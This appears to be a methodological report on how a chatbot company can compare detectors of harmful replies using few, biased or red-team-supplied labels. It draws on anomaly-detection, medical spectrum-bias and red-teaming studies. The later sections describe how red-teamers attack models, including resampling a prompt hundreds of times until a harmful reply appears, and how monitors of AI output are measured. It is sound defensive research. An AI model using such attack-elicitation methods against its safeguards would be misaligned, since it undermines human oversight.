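Models trained on the same benchmark also often make very similar predictions, which Fregonara and colleagues suggest may be one reason why reusing a test set does so little damage. If two classifiers disagree on 8% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is only about 0.3 percentage points.

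The first explanation clearly does not apply with ten anomalies. The second applies in part. If two detectors disagree on only 5% of anomalies, their true recalls differ by at most 0.05, so choosing the wrong one loses little recall. There is also a 60% chance that they give identical results on all ten anomalies, in which case the company has to break the tie some other way. This is roughly the situation with five seeds of the same probe. But if a probe and a prompted language model disagree on 40% of anomalies, the standard error of the difference in recall is about 20 points, and a wrong choice could lower recall by more than that. The results from large benchmarks therefore offer little reassurance to a company that compares different methods on ten labelled anomalies.

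### Anomaly detectors tuned with few anomalies

Škvára, Franců and colleagues ran the largest experiment on anomaly detectors themselves, in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020). They trained 1,364,989 models, using 26 methods on 40 tables of measurements and six image collections. They kept anomalies out of the training data, set aside half of each dataset's anomalies for testing, and could use the rest to choose each method's settings from 100 random candidates. They varied how many of the remaining anomalies they used for this choice, from all to none.

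With no anomalies to tune on, older methods used default settings from the literature. For neural networks, the selected version was the one that gave the lowest anomaly scores to normal validation items.

The chosen models got better with more labelled anomalies, but with only a few, many methods did significantly worse than with none. The one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM), which draws a boundary around the normal data, had the largest drop in performance. The variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal items and gives a high score to items it rebuilds badly, also did somewhat worse.

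Three methods, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), the Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE) and RealNVP, lost accuracy only slowly as the number of labelled anomalies fell. kNN scores an item by its distance to the closest normal examples, WAE is a variant of the VAE, and RealNVP is a neural network that estimates how probable an item is among normal data.

The supplement gives values for both ends of the range. For the tables of measurements, the average rank is out of 24 methods, with 1 being the best. The image results come from collections where the anomalies differ statistically from normal images.

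| Method | Rank on tables, half of the anomalies | Rank on tables, no anomalies | AUROC on images, half of the anomalies | AUROC on images, no anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM | 2.9 | 6.0 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| VAE | 6.5 | 10.4 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| WAE | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| kNN | 8.4 | 6.0 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| RealNVP | 9.0 | 7.1 | not tested | not tested |
| fmGAN | 11.4 | 14.8 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

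A method's rank can improve when it is tuned without anomalies, as kNN's did, because its competitors' performance drops more. The last method, fmGAN, is a network trained against a second network that produces fake examples. It depends almost entirely on anomalies for choosing its settings. On images where the anomaly is a different kind of object, such as a car among aeroplanes, it was the best method when tuned with half of the anomalies, scoring 0.73, but did no better than chance when tuned without any.

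Škvára and colleagues suspect that tuning OC-SVM's settings leads to overfitting. Their search covered three kernels, which are formulas for how similar two items are, and 183 combinations of two other settings for each. The wide search helped when there were plenty of anomalies. Allowing only the usual kernel and fixing one of the settings at a common default worsened the average rank from 2.9 to 8.1 and lowered AUROC by 0.06. But with few anomalies, one of so many combinations is likely to score best by chance.

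By contrast, kNN has little to tune apart from the number of neighbours. But the number of settings can't be the whole explanation, because WAE has more settings than VAE and was still more robust. Škvára and colleagues attribute the robustness of kNN, WAE and RealNVP to their more exact estimates of how likely an item is among normal data.

One weakness of the comparison between few anomalies and none is that the selection metric changed along with the number of labels. It was AUROC with all the available anomalies, but with only some of them it was precision among the validation items with the highest anomaly scores, such as the top 5%. The results for the smallest percentages also mean very little on small datasets. The validation set for images of wood, for example, has about 83 items, so the top 0.1% is less than one item. Škvára and colleagues admit that the choice there is essentially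 arbitrary and that they shouldn't really have reported such results.

The default settings may also look better than they should. Škvára and colleagues conjecture that recommended defaults depend strongly on the datasets in the papers that recommend them, and they used popular datasets. This could partly explain why OC-SVM fell below its result with no anomalies, but not why the VAE did, because the VAE had no default settings.

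The experiment probably also underestimates the harm of tuning on few anomalies, because for most datasets Škvára and colleagues chose the settings with the best average score over five random splits. A company with ten labels would not have five fresh validation sets to average over.

The paper doesn't report results for exactly ten anomalies, so its experiment can't tell us how often tuning on ten labels picks a poor detector. The experiment does show that a few labels can be worse than none for some methods, and that a method's ranking with many anomalies poorly predicts its ranking with few.

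### Choosing among fourteen detectors

Wheat and colleagues counted anomalies directly, using simulated healthy and faulty products described by either two or ten measured features, with 0.5% of the products faulty. Since they knew the true distributions, they could calculate that an ideal detector would reach an AUROC of 99%. They tested each of their fourteen detectors on about 41,000 new products, half of them faulty, so the test results had very little noise.

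The best kind of detector depended mainly on the number of faulty examples. With fewer than about 20, unsupervised methods did best, such as kNN and LOF, which compares the density of data around an item with the density around its neighbours. These methods were trained only on healthy products, although their settings were chosen with the help of faulty ones.

Methods trained on both healthy and faulty products overtook those trained only on healthy ones somewhere between 20 and 50 faulty examples. The methods that did so were ordinary supervised classifiers when the data had two features, and semi-supervised methods, which combine a classifier with an unsupervised method, when it had ten. Adding more healthy products made little difference.

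The test AUROC of a support vector machine trained on both faulty and non-faulty products varied far more when there were few faulty examples. With two features and five faulty examples, it ranged from 15.5% to 94.8% in the middle 95% of simulations. With 50 faulty examples, the range was 97.6% to 98.7%. kNN's range was already 97.4% to 98.4% with five.

They then imitated a developer who picks the detector with the highest validation AUROC, measured by five-fold cross-validation. With five faulty examples, each fold contained just one. They published how often each detector won on validation and how often each was best on the test data, which gives a minimum rate of wrong choices. With ten features and ten faulty examples, for instance, LOF or kNN was best in 97% of simulations, but validation picked one of them in only 65%, so at least 32% of the choices were wrong.

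| Faulty examples | Wrong choices, two features | AUROC drop, two features | Wrong choices, ten features | AUROC drop, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 41% | 47.6 | at least 37% | 13.1 |
| 10 | at least 39% | 12.6 | at least 32% | 9.4 |
| 25 | at least 26% | 5.2 | at least 27% | 4.1 |
| 50 | at least 47% | 3.7 | at least 26% | 2.2 |

The drop is how many percentage points the chosen detector's test AUROC fell below its validation AUROC, and 2.5% of simulations had a larger drop than the one shown. It measures optimism, so it doesn't directly give the selection loss. But validation AUROC can't exceed 100%, so with two features and five faulty examples, the chosen detector's true AUROC was below 53% in the worst 2.5% of simulations. That is close to chance, even though several detectors in the study reached 97% or more with the same data.

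With more faulty examples, wrong choices mattered less because the leading detectors were almost equally good, but wrong choices did not become steadily rarer. With two features and 50 faulty examples, at least 47% of choices were wrong, but picking kNN instead of the support vector machine would have lowered AUROC by about half a percentage point at most. A wrong choice could matter more with ten features and ten faulty examples, where kNN's AUROC stayed between 96.5% and 97.5%, while that of XGBOD, a semi-supervised method, ranged from 88.5% to 97.1%. Validation picked XGBOD in 12% of simulations, although it was best in only 3%.

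Wheat and colleagues suggest that methods with many parameters are more likely to do best on validation without being best on test data. With two features and five faulty examples, FTTransformer, a neural network, came first in 8% of the validation comparisons but wasn't among the five detectors that were most often best on the test data. With five or ten faulty examples, a developer who always used kNN would have avoided most of the damage from picking a poor detector. But the developer would have to know beforehand to choose kNN, which might do worse on data with a different shape.

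The validation miss rate is also hard to trust, because it predicted the test miss rate much less accurately than validation AUROC predicted test AUROC. With ten anomalies, five-fold cross-validation puts two in each fold, so a fold's miss rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The simulation is still easier than the company's situation in one respect, because its labelled faults came from the same distribution as the faults in the test data. Sampling noise and overfitting therefore caused all of these wrong choices, without any label bias.

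## What happens when the labelled anomalies are the easy ones?

Wheat and colleagues could draw their labelled faults from the same distribution as the faults in their test data, but the chatbot company can't do that with harmful replies. Its labels from complaints and earlier flags are mainly easy anomalies, and such labels can rank the worse detector first, as happened with detectors C and D. Whether this happens depends on how much the labels over-represent easy cases and on how differently the detectors perform on easy and hard ones.

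### Recall as a weighted average

Divide the anomalies into kinds. If *p*(*k*) is the share of kind *k* among the anomalies that occur in use, and *r*(*k*) is a detector's recall on that kind, then

recall in use = Σ *p*(*k*) · *r*(*k*).

Among the labels, kind *k* has a different share *q*(*k*), so

expected recall on the labels = Σ *q*(*k*) · *r*(*k*).

Label bias therefore changes the weights but not the recall on each kind. This holds only if the labelled anomalies of each kind are typical of it. If the company has labelled only the clumsiest scams, for example, it has to split scams into finer kinds before the formulas apply.

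Now suppose there are two kinds, overt and subtle. Overt anomalies make up 20% of the harm in use but 90% of the labels.

| | Recall on overt | Recall on subtle | Recall on the labels | Recall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector G | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Detector H | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The company picks G because it scores best on the labelled examples. Of 100 harmful replies a day, G misses 64, while H would have missed 35.

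The labels overstate the recall of both detectors, but not equally. With two kinds,

overstatement = (*q* − *p*) × (recall on overt − recall on subtle),

where *p* and *q* are now the overt shares in use and among the labels. The first factor is 0.7 for both detectors. The second is 0.78 for G and only 0.25 for H, so the labels overstate G's recall by 0.55 and H's by 0.18. The detector whose recall drops most on subtle anomalies gains most from the bias.

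G leads by 0.13 on overt anomalies and H leads by 0.40 on subtle ones, so G wins on any mix in which the overt share exceeds

0.40 / (0.13 + 0.40) ≈ 75%.

To choose correctly, the company needs to know whether the overt share in use is above or below 75%, but not the exact mix. It also needs both detectors' recall on subtle anomalies, and 100 of its labels would include only about ten of those. If the detectors succeed or fail independently within each kind, H's lead of 0.40 on subtle anomalies has a standard error of 0.20. Changing the lead by one standard error moves the tipping point to 61% or 82%, both still far above the true share of 20%.

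The labels must be very unbalanced to reverse the ranking of this pair. The ratio of overt to subtle anomalies is 1:4 in use and 9:1 among the labels, so an overt anomaly is 36 times as likely to be labelled as a subtle one. H would still have ranked higher if that factor were below about 12. For detectors C and D, a factor of three is enough to reverse the ranking.

Collecting more labels from the same source makes the choice worse. The table is based on the same assumption of independence within each kind, and on the company breaking ties at random.

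| Labels | Probability of picking G | Average recall in use of the detector picked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.36 |

Choosing between the detectors by coin toss would give an average recall of 0.50. With ten labels, the company sometimes picks the better detector because of noise, but with a larger sample this no longer happens. With 1,000 labels, the company would also report a 95% interval of about 88% to 92% for the recall of a detector that catches 36% of the harm in use.

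### What biased labels do to training

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured recall separately on different kinds of anomaly. They compared detectors trained only on normal items with detectors that also learned from labelled anomalies of one kind. Their measure is the relative scoring bias,

ξ(*s*, *s*′) = TPR(*s*′, τ′) − TPR(*s*, τ),

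where TPR, the true positive rate, is recall, *s* and *s*′ are two detectors' scores, and the thresholds τ and τ′ give both the same false positive rate. Despite its name, ξ is simply the second detector's lead in recall. G's lead over H is 0.08 on the labels and −0.29 in use.

They also proved how many items are enough to estimate ξ. Let α be the share of anomalies in a sample of *n* items. The estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

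*n* ≥ (8/ε²) · [log(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · ((2 − α)/α)² + log(2/δ) · *L*/(1 − α)],

where *L* depends on how smoothly the scores of the two detectors are distributed. The required sample grows with 1/ε².

The bound is too loose for planning. If half the sample is anomalies, its first term alone requires about 31,000 items to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability. The paired standard error suggests that about 150 anomalies would be enough to compare two detectors that have fixed thresholds and disagree on 40% of the anomalies.

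A more serious limit for the company is that the theorem assumes independent, representative samples of both normal items and anomalies. With biased labels, the estimate converges just as well, but to the difference on the mix of anomalies that were labelled. For G and H, it would converge to 0.08, which has the wrong sign.

For the experiments, Ye and colleagues used three datasets: Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags; StatLog, satellite images of soil; and radio measurements of normal and abusive use of a mobile network. They tested six models from two families:

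- Deep SVDD is a neural network that learns to place normal items close to a central point, and its anomaly score is the distance from that point. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier (HSC) also learn from labelled anomalies, which they push away from the centre.
- The autoencoder, like the VAE that Škvára and colleagues tested, scores an item by how badly it rebuilds it. The supervised autoencoder and the autoencoding binary classifier also learn from labelled anomalies.

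In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, tops were the normal class. Every model trained on 6,000 tops, and the models that use labels also trained on 600 anomalies from a single class. Each threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate, and recall was then measured on every other class and on unused images of the labelled class. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Kind of anomaly | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, trained on shirts | Deep SAD, trained on sneakers |
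|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Training on shirts also helped Deep SAD detect pullovers and coats, but its recall on boots fell from 0.92 to 0.29. Similarly, in the radio data, training on one type of narrowband attack raised Deep SAD's recall on both narrowband types from almost zero to above 0.9, but lowered its recall on the two wideband types from 0.99 to 0.38 and 0.50.

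Training on labelled anomalies did harm mainly when they were hard to detect. Shirts look like tops, and Deep SVDD caught only 9% of them. Sneakers look nothing like tops, and training on them did little damage, although HSC's recall on trousers fell from 0.32 to 0.11. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal items force a larger change in the scores, which affects other kinds of anomaly unevenly.

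Training on labelled examples of easy anomalies did little harm, but it didn't help detect the hard kinds. Deep SAD trained on sneakers was no better at finding pullovers or coats than Deep SVDD, which had seen no anomalies.

Mixing the labels restored most of the lost recall. When 10% of the labelled anomalies were sneakers and the rest shirts, Deep SAD's recall was 0.87 on boots and 0.84 on sandals, and it kept its gains on coats and pullovers. Recall on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, stayed at 0.06.

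### From training sets to validation sets

These experiments biased the training labels. Ye and colleagues did not choose between detectors on a biased validation set, so applying their results to that choice is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because they published each trained detector's recall on each kind of anomaly, and a detector's expected score on any validation set is a weighted average of those recalls.

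Suppose a developer trains Deep SAD with shirts as the labelled anomalies and validates on held-out shirts. Deep SAD beats Deep SVDD by 0.71 to 0.09, so the developer picks it. If the anomalies in deployment turn out to be boots, Deep SAD loses by 0.29 to 0.92. For a mixture of shirts and boots, it is the better choice only if shirts make up more than about half. The training and validation labels share the same bias here, which could easily happen in practice when both come from one collection of past incidents.

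Easy labels cause a different problem. A developer who trains and validates on sneakers would find that all four models that learn from labels have a recall of 1.00. Any of them would be a reasonable choice over Deep SVDD, but the perfect score is far above their recall on coats, which is between 0.13 and 0.16. The tie also hides their differences on trousers, where recall ranges from 0.11 for HSC to 0.58 for the two autoencoders. Validating on more sneakers would not reveal those differences.

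### Does a wider range of labels help?

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Deep SAD, reports tests that varied how many kinds of anomaly were labelled. The tests used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each test treated one of a dataset's ten classes as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Labelled anomalies always made up 5% of the training data, but they came from one, two, three or five of the nine anomalous classes. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, on all nine kinds of anomaly.

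| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, no labelled anomalies | 86.5 | 76.2 | 58.6 |
| Deep SAD, one labelled kind | 91.2 | 78.2 | 71.8 |
| Deep SAD, five labelled kinds | 97.3 | 87.3 | 80.4 |
| Ordinary classifier, one labelled kind | 83.6 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary classifier, five labelled kinds | 96.9 | 75.3 | 60.9 |

Since the number of labels stayed the same, the improvement came from their variety. But not all of it is improvement on unfamiliar anomalies, because the test also gets easier as more kinds are labelled. Eight of the nine kinds in the test are new to the detector when one kind is labelled, but only four are new when five are labelled.

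Another reason the ordinary classifier scored 56.7 is that anomalies made up 10% of the unlabelled training data in this experiment, and the classifier treated them all as normal. When the unlabelled data was clean and one kind of anomaly was labelled, it scored 76.8. Raising that kind's share of the training data from 5% to 20% increased the score only to 81.4. Deep SVDD scored 89.2 on the same clean data without any labelled anomalies.

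The classifier gained almost nothing from more varied labelled anomalies on CIFAR-10, and Ruff and colleagues suggest that it had too few labels there. Variety therefore won't necessarily help a detector that can't learn the labelled kinds.

An experiment in *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of training a classifier on unrepresentative anomalies. It used MNIST digits in seven colours. Red digits were normal, and so was the digit one in any colour. A classifier trained with only blue anomalies reached an AUROC of 75% on anomalies of all colours. Another classifier, trained with varied coloured letters in place of real anomalies, reached 98%.

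Liznerski and colleagues then trained a network to alter each anomaly until the detector classified it as normal. For the second classifier, the network made digits red or changed them into ones, as it should. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, the altered images looked roughly normal only when the original digit was blue. They conclude that this classifier was biased towards treating blue as the sign of an anomaly.

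They don't report its score on blue anomalies alone, which is the score a developer with only blue labels would see, but it was presumably much higher than 75%. The experiment compares only two classifiers, with one definition of normal. The letters also differed from the blue digits in more than colour, so the 23-point gap doesn't measure the effect of colour bias alone.

The studies by Ruff, Ye, Liznerski and their colleagues date from 2019 to 2024 and use small networks, mostly on simple images. Probes and prompted judges may generalise better from one kind of harm to another because they start from a language model that has already learned a lot about harmful text, but the weighted average still applies to them.

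### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers recognised the same problem decades earlier. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, warned that a test can look more accurate than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of both ill and healthy people. They argued that including such a range, and diagnosing patients independently of the test result, might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment about two tests, one of which measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release into the blood.

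The effect, now called spectrum bias or the spectrum effect, arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the line between ill and healthy. Severe cases are far from that line, so a study made up mostly of severe cases includes few people the test is likely to misclassify.

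In the simulations, 20% of people had the disease. The test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 85% when the underlying trait varied smoothly across the population and 98% when the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

Case-control studies, which recruit known patients and, separately, people without the disease, are especially vulnerable to this problem. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, points out that these studies don't start with people whose condition is unknown, so they tend to include clearer cases than a doctor meets. A company that combines known harmful replies with a separate sample of harmless ones is running a case-control study. It can at least choose the harmless replies at random, which removes that half of the problem.

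For the size of the effect, the standard source is Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, who examined 184 studies. According to the review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, they found that case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold compared with designs that recruited ill and healthy people together. The measure is the diagnostic odds ratio,

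[*R*/(1 − *R*)] / [*F*/(1 − *F*)],

with *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate, so "threefold" doesn't mean three times the recall. At an unchanged false positive rate, tripling the odds ratio turns a true recall of 60% into an apparent 82%, or 80% into 92%.

Lijmer and colleagues also found an overestimate by a factor of about 1.3 (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9) when the people who established the true diagnosis knew the test result. The company can avoid the same mistake by hiding detector scores from the reviewers who label its replies.

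The size of the effect varies between tests. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis, left out four studies with separate control groups and found no material change in overall accuracy. But only five studies remained, and their pooled sensitivity of 0.80 had an interval from 0.59 to 0.92, so a considerable bias is still possible. The four studies were also excluded for their choice of controls, which mainly affects the false positive rate.

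The medical studies give strong evidence that easy cases inflate a test's scores, but much weaker evidence that they lead people to choose the wrong test. If easy cases tripled every test's odds ratio, the best test would still rank first. Rankings are more clearly at risk when researchers compare scores from different samples. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 97% in a case-control study and 72% in the general population. A rival measured only in the general population, with a sensitivity of 80%, would look worse than the first test's 97% but be the better test. The company would make the same mistake if it compared a supplier's published recall with its own detector's recall on different labels.

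### When easy anomalies are enough

Easy anomalies can sometimes still show which detector is better. If one detector has higher recall on every kind of harm, it also has higher recall on every possible mix, so label bias can't change the ranking. This may happen when one detector is better at classifying text in general, which should help it catch both easy and hard harm.

The Fashion-MNIST results come close to such a case. The autoencoder trained only on tops had higher recall than Deep SVDD on eight of the nine kinds of anomaly, all except dresses. A developer choosing between the two could have validated on boots, the easiest kind, and still chosen the better one for almost any mix of anomalies.

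With many candidates, what matters is how closely recall on easy anomalies tracks recall on hard ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the two across candidates, and let *s* be the standard deviation of their true recalls on hard anomalies. Under the bell-shaped model used earlier for selection loss, a company that picks the best candidate using unlimited easy labels gains on average

ρ · κ · *s*

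in recall on hard anomalies over an average candidate. If it uses a few hard labels instead, with measurement noise *e*, it gains

(*s*/σ) · κ · *s*, where σ = √(*s*² + *e*²).

Easy labels are therefore the better guide to hard anomalies whenever ρ exceeds *s*/σ. With a mean recall of 0.6 and *s* = 0.1, *s*/σ is 0.54 for ten hard labels and 0.90 for 100. At a correlation of 0.5, thousands of easy labels would be a slightly worse guide than ten hard ones. At a correlation of 0.8, they would be a considerably better guide than ten hard ones, which is a good reason to use them.

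To check the correlation, the company needs some hard anomalies and each candidate's results on each kind. Three things can mislead it:

- Noise hides part of the correlation. With ten hard labels in the example above, the observed correlation would be only about 0.54 even if the true one were perfect.
- All the candidates face the same ten items, so testing 200 candidates doesn't make up for an unrepresentative ten.
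- Broken candidates fail on everything, which can produce a high correlation across the whole search even when the leading candidates trade easy anomalies against hard ones. The company should therefore also look at the leaders separately.

Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend checking whether a test's sensitivity differs between subgroups. This shows whether a single recall figure will carry over to a different mix of anomalies, but not which detector to choose. H's recall differs between overt and subtle anomalies, for example, and H is still the right detector to pick. To choose between two detectors, the company has to test whether the one with higher recall on one kind of anomaly has lower recall on another.

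A developer can also hide one known kind of anomaly, choose a detector using the others, and measure how much recall that choice loses on the hidden kind. The published Fashion-MNIST results allow a simple version of this test, with two detectors trained only on tops and four trained on tops and shirts. A developer who validates on bags would pick the plain autoencoder, which catches 70% of them. It is also the best of the six on trousers, boots, sandals and sneakers. But it catches only 15% of coats, while all four detectors trained on shirts catch 92%.

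Bags were therefore a good guide to four other kinds but a very bad guide to coats. The developer could learn this only because somebody had labelled some coats, so the check can't cover a kind of harm that nobody has labelled yet.

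## What do labels supplied by red-teamers represent?

When nobody has labelled examples of a kind of harm, red-teamers can write some. Companies would prefer natural examples but hire red-teamers because natural ones may be too rare to find, too private to share or too unfamiliar to recognise.

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents involving AI systems and found only 68 harmful conversations that met their criteria, one of which was that a significant part of the text had to be public. They note that incidents organisations keep private are missing. The chatbot company can read its own traffic, but its reviewers will mostly notice the harm they already know to look for. Red-teamers also miss some kinds of harm. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that even after extensive testing, some failures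 appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

Red-teaming widens the range of examples. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on judging when to intervene in the work of AI agents, added 512 red-team examples of unsafe behaviour to its training data. These multiplied the share of reporting faults by 7.9 and of incident-response failures by 3.2, both of which were rare among the recorded agents. With such examples, a company can measure a detector's recall on more kinds of harm, but it still doesn't know how common each kind is in use, because the red team chose the mix.

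### Who the testers are and what they are paid for

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project in unusual detail. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on its language models. Most of the recruits worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations.

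Payment per conversation rewards speed. A tester who has found a working attack can earn more by repeating it with small changes than by looking for a new idea that may fail, and a bonus for each success would strengthen that incentive. Anthropic's instructions encouraged variety. Testers had to describe their plan before each attack, and the five conversations in a set were typically on five different topics. Even so, about 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects their ideas and habits.

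The instructions also shaped the labels. Anthropic encouraged testers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, which protected them but probably left the most disturbing kinds of harm under-represented. It also asked them not to use obvious profanity, which real users have no reason to avoid. Of the 115 testers who answered a survey, none was under 25 and only one identified as Hispanic or Latino. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) were on a single model, so the examples partly reflect that model's weaknesses.

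Teams that start from the same public prompts, or use the same language model to write attacks, will repeat each other's ideas, which further narrows the range of attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets, merges two of them for evaluation because they use identical system prompts. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. On such a collection, a detector could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. *StepSafe* reduces this risk by pairing every red-team violation with a matching harmless example.

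### Why fifty examples can be worth six

Suppose red-teamers give the company fifty harmful outputs, in five attack families of ten. A detector that catches one member of a family will probably catch the others, because they share an idea. Let *m* be the size of a family, and let *r* now stand for the correlation between outcomes within it. This correlation is 0 if the outcomes are independent, and 1 if the detector always catches either the whole family or none of it.

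If the detector's recall is *R*, each of the *n* examples contributes *R*(1 − *R*) to the variance of the number of catches. Each example also has *m* − 1 relatives, and each of these adds a further *rR*(1 − *R*). Dividing the total by *n*² gives

variance of measured recall = [*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The last factor is the design effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends dividing the number of examples by the design effect to get an effective sample size. With *r* = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the fifty examples carry about as much information as six independent ones (50/8.2 ≈ 6).

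A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. It is roughly the correlation for a detector that catches 10, 10, 10, 9 and 1 of the ten examples in each of five families. That detector's measured recall is 80%, with a standard error of 16 percentage points instead of the 6 that the company would calculate if it treated the fifty examples as independent. The sudden jump in MTK's recall on one attack family also suggests a high correlation, because most of that family must have had nearly the same score.

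Adding more variants to the same five families barely helps. One example from each family would be worth five independent examples, and the other 45 together add only about as much as one more. However many variants the testers write, five families can't be worth more than 5/0.8, or 6.25, independent examples. Fifty examples in 25 families of two would be worth 28 independent examples.

Families of unequal size make the problem worse. If one family has 30 examples and the other four have five each, the average size is still ten, but the same calculation gives an effective sample size of three. The large family also makes up 60% of the score, so a detector that happens to recognise that one idea will look good.

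Variants can also create false certainty about which of two detectors is better. Suppose one detector catches all ten variants of an idea, the other misses them all, and the two agree on everything else. McNemar's test treats these as ten independent disagreements and gives a 0.2% probability of a split this uneven if the detectors were equally good. But the detectors disagree about only one idea, which is not evidence of a general difference between them.

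Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, takes the strict view that a hundred attempts count as one trial if the tester adapts each attempt to the result of the last, and that a second trial requires a fresh start with a different tester or random seed. Kaur also warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation, and that the exact interval is not valid for it. A beta-binomial model, which lets recall vary between families, is more suitable, although no model can estimate that variation well from five families.

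### Counts measure effort

If testers submit forty examples of one family and ten of another, the company learns how the testers spent their time but not how often users would produce examples of each family. The labels can therefore favour the wrong detector, as they did with G and H. Counting families instead of examples would remove the effect of variants, but giving every family equal weight is just as arbitrary.

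*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response, estimates something definite only if the testers have specified a distribution of goals and drawn their prompts from it. Red-teaming often aims instead to prove that a certain failure can happen. A single example is enough for that, and the number of examples then has no particular meaning.

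Repeated attempts distort the counts further. One published attack method generates 392 responses to each prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the probability that at least one of the 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. A tester who keeps any harmful response would therefore collect an example from almost every such prompt, even though a user who asks once has only a 1% chance of getting one. Anthropic's testers saw two replies at every turn and chose the more harmful one, which has the same effect on a smaller scale.

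### Examples that the current detector missed

Labels can also over-represent hard cases. Suppose detector J is already running and catches 80 of the 100 harmful outputs that testers produce. The testers report only the 20 it missed, and the company uses those 20 to compare J with two possible replacements.

| | Caught, of the 80 that J caught | Caught, of the 20 that J missed | Recall on all 100 | Recall on the 20 reported |
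|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector J | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Detector K | 56 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Detector L | 78 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

J scores zero on the reported examples, whatever its quality, because they include only cases it missed. L, which might be a retrained version of J, is the best of the three detectors, but it scores badly on these examples because it shares many of J's blind spots. K is the worst of the three, but it scores highest because its errors are unrelated to J's.

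The 20 examples do suit the choice of a second detector to use alongside J, because only the outputs that J misses matter for that choice. J and K together would catch 94 of the 100, while J and L would catch 87, so K is the better addition if both add equally many false positives. The company therefore has to know how testers selected their examples, and whether it is replacing J or adding to it.

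Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this distortion on four tests of language understanding. They used AFLite, a procedure that removes the items simple classifiers can answer correctly using one model's internal representations. They repeated the filtering with each of 18 models and scored all 18 on the remaining items.

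Filtering made the tests much harder. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also depended on which model was used to filter the test. Nearly every model ranked lower when it was the one used, and none ranked higher.

Phang and colleagues examined test items that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one collection, the targeted model scored well below chance, while most others scored around chance. They draw no strong conclusion from this, because their comparison included only two of the targeted models. These tests date from 2021 and don't concern harm, but a detector faces the same disadvantage on examples that testers chose because it failed on them.

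### When the label itself is doubtful

Filtering also raises the share of items with doubtful labels. In two of the tests, five people had labelled each item, and Phang and colleagues found that these labellers agreed less on the items left after filtering, especially when the filtering used strong models. The researchers couldn't tell whether those items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

A small number of wrong labels can become a large share of a filtered set. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs labelled harmful are harmless. A detector flags 80 of the 95 harmful ones and, correctly, none of the five. If testers keep only the 20 it didn't flag, a quarter of the new set is mislabelled. Another detector could then score higher on that set by flagging harmless text.

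Some red-team prompts labeled as policy violations are not clear violations. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier study had written as violations of providers' rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two.

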